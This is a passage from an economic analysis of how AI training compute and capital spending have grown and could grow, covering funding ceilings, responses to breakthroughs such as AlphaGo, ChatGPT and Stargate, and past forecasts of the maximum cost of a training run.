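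At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 cost borderline plausible but doubts that anyone will pay the 2030 cost unless AI has become much more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Training compute would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. The second increase would also help less, because developers will have used up most of the natural text available for training.

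A commenter on the post expected a milder slowdown, arguing that chip factories could keep expanding after investment levels off, partly because chip designers would have to accept lower profit margins. Compute might then grow by a factor of 1.56 a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Nesov replied that eliminating the margins would be a one-time gain, saving less than three years.

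### How much of the growth came from money

Two other estimates divide the growth in training compute in the same way. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, cover the decade before his takeoff report. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that since 2020, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The table gives the rates in orders of magnitude a year so that they can be added.

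| Estimate | More spending | Cheaper computing | Spending's share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's slides | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Nesov | 0.37 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Epoch AI | 0.54 | 0.17 | 76% |

The estimates agree that spending explains most of the growth in compute, but its share of AI's progress is less certain because algorithms have improved too. Davidson's slides put that improvement at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which makes spending responsible for half of the total. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The small training runs behind most of the 2026 Claude models support his claim. Nesov guesses, in a reply on backslashN's thread, that new methods in 2026 made Anthropic's training compute about three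 times as effective.

All this weakens the claim that bigger training runs drove recent progress. It is weaker evidence against the claim that bigger budgets did, because labs find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips.

### How much further total spending can rise

TrendForce expects spending growth at the nine companies it tracks to slow from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027, according to EconoTimes. The table shows how spending would grow from the 2026 total of $957 billion at each rate.

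| Year | At 106% growth a year | At 60% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.96 trillion | $0.96 trillion |
| 2027 | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2028 | $4.1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 2029 | $8.4 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $17.2 trillion | $6.3 trillion |

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts US AI investment at $581 billion, or 1.8% of output, which implies US output of about $32 trillion. A wartime share of about 40% of that output would be roughly $13 trillion. This is about 13 times what the nine companies are spending in 2026, so total spending has room to grow by only about one order of magnitude. It would pass $13 trillion in 2030 at the faster rate and in 2032 at the slower one.

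This calculation compares the worldwide spending of nine companies with the output of one country. If we count only investment inside the United States, the present share is 1.8% of output, and raising it to 40% would be a 22-fold increase, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Without a war effort, spending has much less room to grow. Goldman Sachs finds that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of output, and 5% is less than three times the present share.

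Other countries could add to the total. Goldman Sachs equates $1 trillion of AI investment with 0.9% of world output, so 40% of world output would be about $44 trillion, or 46 times the nine companies' spending. But every country would have to spend at wartime levels at the same time, and the total would be only about half an order of magnitude above the American figure.

AI could also make the economy larger, which could support much higher AI spending over a decade or more but would do little to fund a jump within a year or two. Even if output grew every year at the 23% that GATE predicts for 2027, it would take about 11 years to rise tenfold. Nesov's argument also allows for this case, since he expects funding to level off only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success.

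Past forecasts give more reason for doubt. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion in 2026 capital spending for eight of the nine companies. By May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the figure for all nine at $830 billion, and five months later it was $957 billion. Adding ByteDance and paying more for memory explain some of the increase, but the first forecast was still far too low to treat as a limit.

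Financial analysts now expect spending to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their average forecast rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts may be cautious about distant years. If they are too cautious again, spending will flatten later and at a higher level, and companies would reach the same $13 trillion ceiling sooner.

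The labs' own fundraising cannot continue on trend for long either. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) extrapolates the capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 a year. On that trend, the three would have received the equivalent of more than 60% of all US venture capital under management by July 2027, and more than the world's total wealth by 2033. The trend has to break unless AI creates a great deal of new wealth, but the extrapolation doesn't show when. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

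### Room to concentrate compute

A single training run can grow much more than total spending because it uses so little of the world's compute. A run of 1e26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization. That is about 0.2% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. A run the size of Grok 3's, at 4e26 FLOP, would use about 0.8%.

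Raising the largest run's share of compute from 0.8% to the 30% that Davidson's model allows would make that run about 36 times bigger without increasing the industry's budget. Starting from 0.2%, the run would become about 150 times bigger. Any increase in one run of much more than a factor of ten therefore has to come mainly from concentrating compute, either within one lab or by pooling machines from several owners.

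For a lab that wants a much larger model next year, the industry's total spending matters less than the share the lab can get, and this is the best reply to the claim that the slack has gone. But labs are already using up the room to increase their share. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

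After that, the two labs could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

The largest single sites may already be falling behind Nesov's trend. His $140 billion system of 2028 would be as fast as about 15 million H100s. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 on its dashboard as the largest known AI data center in November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In a later comment on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov expected training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028, rather than the 5 gigawatts that the earlier trend implied. He also moved his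 estimate for the end of fairly fast growth to between 2029 and 2031, when a lab would be spending at least $50 billion a year on training compute and perhaps as much again on serving customers.

### What happens to progress when spending flattens

If spending flattens before the decisive system arrives, progress toward it should slow. How much it slows depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that they cannot. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

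In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so steady progress requires ever more compute for experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, the result is a simple rule:

**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute**

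When growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI is further from that threshold when growth slows.

They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but were trained with the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires, with some leveling off among the largest models. They do not consider this result decisive, and it does not test the more disputed assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete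 Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced the time horizon, predicts a smaller effect because more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the slowdown in compute.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that when spending flattens, the decisive system is still a factor of 100 away in compute and algorithms combined. The table gives rates in orders of magnitude a year, using Epoch AI's figures for compute and the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year.

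| Case | Spending | Chips | Algorithms | Total | Years to gain a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Spending flat, algorithms unaffected | 0 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| Spending flat, algorithms slow in line with compute | 0 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| Spending flat, AI doubles the pace of algorithms | 0 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.6 |

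In the last case, AI does enough of the research to cancel the effect of flat budgets. Davidson's slides assume a similar doubling, from 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, as AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. The model by Whitfill and colleagues rules this out by assuming that extra research labor, human or artificial, doesn't help. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering work 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 15% to 20% faster, because engineering is one part of research and experiments still need chips. That is far short of a doubling, though better tools will raise the figure.

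Progress would continue if budgets stopped growing, because companies would still add chips every year, and each year's chips would be better. If newly installed compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then froze, the total stock of compute would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, before settling toward 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve. These figures ignore chips that owners retire.

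Labs also need time to learn how to use new hardware. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not obviously slow until 2031 or 2032. Nesov thinks a system that has not arrived by then could take decades more.

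## How investors and governments have responded to AI breakthroughs

The AI breakthroughs of the past decade partly test whether budgets jump or rise in steps. Spending should multiply within a year or two of an event that changes investors' minds if budgets jump, but rise only after new products have had time to earn money if investors wait for results. So far, no breakthrough has led companies or governments to raise their total AI spending tenfold within two years.

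### AlphaGo and the national plans

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two days after the match, South Korea's government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI by 2020 (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*). Part of the money was for a research center shared with companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye said the "AlphaGo shock" had persuaded the country to take AI seriously before it was too late.

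The pledge came quickly but amounted to only about 200 billion won a year over five years. The first increases after it were modest. In May 2018, the science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure by 2022, OpenGov Asia reported. The Government of South Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set aside 1.7 trillion won for 2020, 50% more than the year before, but that also covered data and networks.

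The steep rise came almost ten years after the match. The government's 2026 plan gave AI 10.1 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI, 35.3 Trillion Won for R&D*. The programs it covered had received about 3.2 trillion won in 2025, so their funding roughly tripled. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) puts the science ministry's share for 2027 at 9.4 trillion won, or 57% of the government's AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. That would be about five times the 2025 figure, if officials counted the same kinds of programs each time. The 2026 plan was also the first budget of a new president, Lee Jae Myung, so the change of government may explain the increase better than any AI result.

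Other Korean figures are larger because they cover different spending. In November 2026, Lee promised 21.3 trillion won for 2027, but that figure includes chipmaking, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Yonhap/APP's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund* reports that a state investment fund also planned to put 10 trillion won into AI in 2026.

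South Korea could multiply its budget so quickly because it started from a low level. Its budget of 16.5 trillion won is about $12 billion, which Amazon now invests in two weeks. The 2026 plan included 2.1 trillion won for 15,000 AI chips, which would bring the government's total to 35,000. By comparison, a single OpenAI data center in Texas holds the equivalent of about a million H100s.

China took longer to respond. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the State Council issued a national AI plan on July 20, 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo's victory. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) suggests that the match helped prompt the plan, but also notes that the plan resembled an earlier proposal for state investment and that companies such as Baidu may have advised on it. AlphaGo may therefore have hastened a policy that already had supporters.

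China's AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, call it a list of wishes with little explanation of how to achieve them beyond spending money. They also think the science ministry, whose influence was waning, promoted AI partly to remain relevant.

Foreign observers greatly overestimated how much China was spending on AI. A speaker at a US Air Force event put the figure at $12 billion and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, used samples of grants and calls for proposals to estimate AI's share of China's research budget. They estimated civilian spending at $1.7 to $5.7 billion in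 2018, and military spending at no more than about $2.7 billion.

The range is wide because many projects were hard to classify. Of 594 civilian projects in the calls, 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a generous one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their estimate, but were more confident that spending did not reach tens of billions of dollars a year. Their estimate covers a single year, so it cannot show how much spending rose after AlphaGo.

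### Company spending after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Vanguard gives the hyperscalers' capital expenditure for each year since 2020, using analysts' average forecast for 2026.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change from previous year | AI events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | |
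| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | ChatGPT, in November |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | OpenAI's o1, late in the year |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | Stargate and DeepSeek's R1, in January |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | AI results in mathematics |

Capital spending grew by about two-thirds in the two years after GPT-3's release. Much of that growth probably had nothing to do with GPT-3, since these companies were also building ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

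Capex fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT came out only a month before 2023 began, and by then companies had probably settled much of their spending for that year. Total capex can also stay flat or fall while AI spending rises. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's cloud division has accounted for only 44% of the company's capex over the past ten years, so a cut in warehouse construction could have offset a rise in spending on AI chips.

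Capex growth then accelerated for three years in a row, but spending did not overtake its earlier trend until 2025. Capex had grown by an average of 28% a year from 2020 to 2022, and at that rate it would have reached $261 billion in 2024, more than companies actually spent. In 2026, spending should be about 1.8 times the trend. However, two years make a weak baseline, and growth was already slowing before ChatGPT. If the trend is based on 2022's growth of 21% instead, spending overtook it in 2024.

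The pause in 2023 fits the view that investors wait for results. Companies had a year to see how many people would pay for ChatGPT and similar products before they raised their budgets sharply. In Davidson's model, by contrast, spending grows faster as soon as the wake-up occurs.

Construction delays could also produce this pattern. Even if executives had decided in December 2022 to spend far more, most of the payments would have come later, as buildings went up and suppliers delivered chips. Annual capex figures therefore do not show whether executives were slow to decide or decided quickly and took a long time to carry out the plan.

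Someone who expects a jump in spending could also reply that ChatGPT was not a wake-up call. Millions of people used it, but it did not convince investors that AI would soon do a large share of all work. On this reading, companies since 2022 have been reacting to a popular product and have not yet seen evidence that the returns are decisive.

### Reasoning models, Stargate and DeepSeek

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models give better answers when they compute for longer, which gave companies another reason to buy chips, even to run models they had already trained.

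The largest pledge of the period followed within months. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised $500 billion over four years for data centers in the United States, with $100 billion to go into use "immediately". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of work at the project's first site, in Abilene, Texas, to the second quarter of 2024, before o1 came out. The project may therefore not have been a response to o1, despite the timing of the announcement.

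Planned capacity grew much faster than working capacity. In July 2025, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle agreed on another 4.5 gigawatts, which brought Stargate past 5 of its promised 10 gigawatts, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. By September, the partners planned 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already secured more than 10 gigawatts, including over 3 in the previous 90 days.

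In the same month, Epoch AI estimated that only 0.3 gigawatts were operating, all at Abilene. The figures differ because OpenAI counted capacity it had arranged to build or rent, while Epoch AI counted capacity that could run a model. OpenAI made early use of the Abilene site to train GPT-5.5.

By November 2026, Abilene had about a million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion. That is 6% of the $500 billion and less than a third of the sum promised for immediate use 21 months earlier.

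Total spending on Stargate must be higher, because six other sites were under construction. Builders started work on them between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and expected to finish five in late 2028. One of the five, in Milam County, Texas, had no computing power online in July 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) projects it will eventually cost $32.5 billion.

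It is also unclear which spending counts toward the pledge. The original announcement described Stargate as a new company, but heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that OpenAI and Oracle were apparently building the sites outside the joint venture and without the investment company SoftBank. OpenAI later dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft arranged to use a 900-megawatt site next door. An expansion that one company cancels can therefore become another's project, leaving the industry's total spending much the same.

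Epoch AI still thinks there is enough time to finish the full project by 2029, about four years after the announcement. The seven sites would then have more than 9 gigawatts of power, enough to run the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which is as much compute as the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

On January 27, 2025, six days after OpenAI announced Stargate, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% as investors reacted to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* describes DeepSeek's model as matching its rivals' performance at one-eleventh of the hardware cost. Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, which *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks* (Nusca, 2025) calls the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Oracle and the chip companies Arm and Broadcom each lost more than a tenth of their value.

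*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributes Nvidia's one-day loss to doubts about heavy investment in AI infrastructure. Developers who could train good models on fewer chips might buy fewer, but cheaper training also makes each chip more useful, which gives them a reason to buy more. Hyperscaler capex rose by 73% that year, to $416 billion, so the fall in Nvidia's share price was a poor guide to its customers' spending.

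### The 2026 budgets

Companies revise their spending plans during the year, and these revisions provide a more detailed record than annual totals. Fitzgerald collected the 2026 guidance of the four largest spenders at three dates. The table shows the guidance in billions of dollars, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Guidance given in | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
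|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 180 | 125 | over 140 | over 640 |
| July | 220 | 200 | 137.5 | 175 | 732.5 |
| October | 220 | 200 | 140 | 170 | 730 |

The total rose by about 14% between January and October, when the range was $720 to $740 billion. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate; the other three companies' plans rose by 11%. The increase had come by July. Microsoft then cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity, though the company still wanted to spend the money. Its finance chief told analysts that demand exceeded supply.

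AI produced major results in mathematics over the same months. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

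These results have had no visible effect on the 2026 budgets. The four companies gave their October guidance about three weeks after OpenAI posted the manuscripts, and the total was slightly lower than in July. The companies could hardly have spent much more before the end of the year, so their plans for 2027 are more likely to show a response. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. But Google said it continued to expect this, so it had made the plan before its October report.

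In November, SpaceX pledged more than $74 billion for two AI campuses in Arizona and Texas, though nothing links the pledge to the mathematics results. According to Sean (2026), in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes*, the company still needs a county permit, a power contract and a favorable tax vote before it can build everything it has promised. Public votes are due at both sites on December 9.

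Shareholders were less enthusiastic than executives in October, though the evidence is mixed. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13% after it reported quarterly capital spending of $51.4 billion. It was the worst trading day in Alphabet's history. Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% after it reported capital spending of $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted.

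Alphabet and Amazon had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit, while Microsoft had beaten them, so the share price moves do not show that shareholders punished high spending and rewarded restraint. Google's search revenue grew by 12%, less than the 15% analysts expected, and some investors feared that AI was taking away its customers. Neither Alphabet nor Amazon raised its spending plan for the year, so the falls in their share prices were not a response to a higher budget. If investors become less tolerant of spending, companies will find it harder to raise budgets before the revenue arrives, which would make gradual growth more likely.

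### How much of the growth was a reaction

Higher prices account for some of the rise in capex in 2026. TrendForce estimates that memory makes up 47% of the large cloud companies' capex this year, and that contract prices for server memory have risen by about 270%. If both figures applied to the whole $777 billion, the same memory would have cost about $99 billion at the old prices instead of $365 billion, and total capex would have grown by 23% in 2026 instead of 87%. This is an extreme case, because companies will have bought some of their memory before prices had fully risen. But even a much smaller price effect could mean that the quantity of equipment bought grew no faster in 2026 than in 2025, when capex grew by 73%. The increase in guidance between January and July may also partly reflect higher component prices.

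The effects of individual breakthroughs are also hard to separate because breakthroughs have come so often. Companies setting their 2025 budgets had seen two years of ChatGPT revenue, the first reasoning models and their competitors' plans. No comparable group of companies missed this news, so there is no baseline for what companies would have spent without it. Timing can rule out some explanations, as with Abilene and o1, but it cannot show how much of the remaining growth each earlier event caused.

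Hyperscaler capex grew eightfold from 2020 to 2026. The largest two-year increase is 3.2-fold, from 2024 to 2026, and part of it comes from higher memory prices. South Korea's planned fivefold increase from 2025 to 2027 is faster but involves far less money.

Spending on individual training runs has grown faster than either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has grown 3.5-fold a year, or about twelvefold every two years. This rate is an average since 2020, so it can't be attributed to any single breakthrough.

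## Estimates of the most that could be spent on one training run

If the cost of a training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will eventually exceed what anyone can pay. Since 2018, researchers have tried to estimate that limit. Their estimates differ widely, partly because some count the price of the chips and others count only the cost of using them for one run.

### Carey's limits on OpenAI's trend

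OpenAI's 2018 article "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Most of the increase came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, because the chips for the largest runs had cost only a few million dollars, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

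*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated when the largest training run would become too expensive to fund. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Even with chips getting cheaper, the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a government could spend at most 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, on one run, because the Manhattan Project had taken about that share. For a company, Carey set the limit at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development.

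On these figures, the trend would reach the company limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in five to six. Specialized chips that made computing another 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years. (A slip in combining the growth rates makes the first two periods a few months too long.)

The trend ended well before it reached either limit. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) argues that it broke at about the time OpenAI published it. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) cites an estimate by the cloud company Lambda that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. That is not much more than Carey's figure of about $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run three years earlier. Carey was right that the growth could not last, but companies stopped raising the cost of a run when they could still have afforded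 one a thousand times more expensive.

### Cotra's cap of 1% of national output

In 2020, Cotra forecast that spending would rise over a much longer period. In reasoning quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025, which would require spending to double about every six months. She thought several companies were excited enough about AI to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced promising research but little revenue.

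To estimate spending in 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it had a chance of training a transformative model, one with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and Cotra guessed that one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 to $500 billion. A project could therefore cost hundreds of billions, with about $100 billion left for the final run after paying for staff, data and experiments. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. The 28% growth rate that Davidson took from her forecast is continuously compounded, so it means doubling every 2.5 years.

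Cotra capped spending on one run at 1% of the output of the largest national economy. Once spending reached that level, it would grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, from which she inferred that a government could spend about 0.75% of output a year for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be worth more. If the final run takes a fifth of the project's five-year budget, it costs 1% of one year's output.

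A reader of the draft objected to basing the cap on a national economy, because the spender might be a multinational company whose fortunes depend on the whole world. A cap based on world output would be about four times higher. Cotra answered that she had considered world output but would then have wanted to lower the percentage, because people coordinate less well across the world than within a country. She also had more precedents for shares of national output. She was unsure about the choice and suggested it would be better to estimate the profit a company could make from a transformative model and work out how much it should rationally invest.

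The reader replied that spending might not be rational in this sense, since a company could pay for AI with money set aside for exploration or doing good. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend too little, because they might be unable to raise the capital. Another critic regarded the comparison with megaprojects as an upper bound, since governments might never get involved and it was possible that no single company would have enough money. Companies have since come closer to megaproject spending than that critic expected. Amazon and Google each plan capital expenditure of at least $200 billion in 2026, or more than 0.6% of US output, though this covers all purposes, not just one training run.

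Another objection is that a cap on spending does not fix the amount of compute the money buys. One commenter noted that Nvidia charged about $33,000 for an H100 and guessed that it could break even at $1,500. If so, a government that forced Nvidia to sell at cost would get 22 times more compute for its 1%, a gain that would otherwise take about nine years of progress in chips. The $1,500 figure is probably much too low, because it is based on the processor's size and leaves out the expensive memory beside it. But a government that can set prices could still get considerably more compute than a company from the same budget.

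### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). About 30 of the superforecasters forecast how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The respondents' median estimate for 2024 was $35 million. Each also gave a figure that they thought the cost had a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median of these for 2024 was $70 million. Hadshar calculates from their answers for 2024 and 2050 that they expected the cost to double every 8.4 years, reaching only about $300 million in 2050.

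OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament, and Sam Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million. So the largest run had probably passed the high estimate for 2024 by the end of 2022. The forecasters could not have known this, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and one critic of the forecasts estimated that about half of that was compute.

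Forecasters who gave low figures mostly took current costs and added a modest increase. They pointed out that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years and that Meta and Google were cutting expenses. They also expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to offset the growth in model size, and a shortage of text to keep models small. One team cited Carey's post and noted that OpenAI's old trend would bring the largest run to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's whole budget. This is a good reason to reject tenfold growth a year, but it doesn't rule out growth of two or three times a year.

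Those who gave higher figures looked at company budgets and past megaprojects, as Cotra had, and expected spending to rise quickly toward those levels. Cotra's method did better, though she guessed too high. She expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021, and she became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025 after technology shares fell in 2022. Her conservative forecast for 2025, $300 million, was close to what happened.

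The disagreement greatly affects AI forecasts. Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI when it uses the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms. Her own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. Hadshar finds that the growth rate of spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input the tournament covered.

### CSET's 2026 deadline and Epoch AI's figures for 2030

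*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from the Georgetown think tank CSET, extended OpenAI's old trend in training compute and priced it at Google's cloud rates. On that trend, a run at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By May 2023 it would have cost more than the roughly $13 billion spent searching for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

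Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. It had apparently broken already, since by their numbers GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and hardware, and advised governments to attract talent rather than simply outspend rivals on compute. Spending kept growing after the break, and in 2024 Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that the cost of training was roughly tripling each year.

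The exact ceiling hardly matters if spending grows as fast as OpenAI's old trend. Lohn and Musser put the Apollo program at 2.2% of US output a year, four times the peak share that Carey gives for all of NASA. Correcting their figure would change the date when the trend passes Apollo by only seven months. If spending instead doubles every two years, as in Cotra's forecast, a fourfold error in the ceiling changes the date when spending reaches it by four years.

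Slower growth also delays when a run would become unaffordable. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US output around the mid-2030s, some nine years later than in the CSET projection. Heim thought spending would hit a limit before then. To justify spending 1% of output on a single run, Heim told Meyer, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Heim's limit therefore depends on what earlier models can do, whereas Carey and Cotra derived theirs from past projects.

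In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 would cost $140 billion, a figure Sevilla called a naive extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) replaced this projection with three scenarios.

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run of 2030 | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Companies finish the clusters they are building, but disappointing progress stops them from building larger ones |
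| Median | $200 billion | Investment keeps growing about threefold a year, supported by revenue |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect trillions in AI revenue within a decade, and labs get around red tape |

These figures rest partly on judgment. Epoch AI lowered the two larger ones after finding that they implied unreasonable electricity demand in 2030. It also checked the investment path against forecasts by 13 of its own staff.

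The conservative figure already looks too low. OpenAI's site in Abilene has a capital cost of $31.2 billion. That includes buildings, but the largest known site has 50% more H100-equivalents than Abilene. Costs would have to grow about 60% a year from Abilene's in 2026 to reach a $200 billion cluster in 2030, the same rate TrendForce expects for the whole industry in 2027. A $1 trillion cluster would require growth of about 140% a year.

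### What the largest runs cost now

In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that training a frontier model required billions of dollars of hardware, and that the cost of the compute used up was reaching hundreds of millions. The figures for Grok 3 are consistent with this. At the H100's price, with 40% utilization and a four-year chip life, its 4e26 FLOP would use up about $360 million worth of chips. Even without electricity and staff, that is more than the superforecasters' median implied for 2050.

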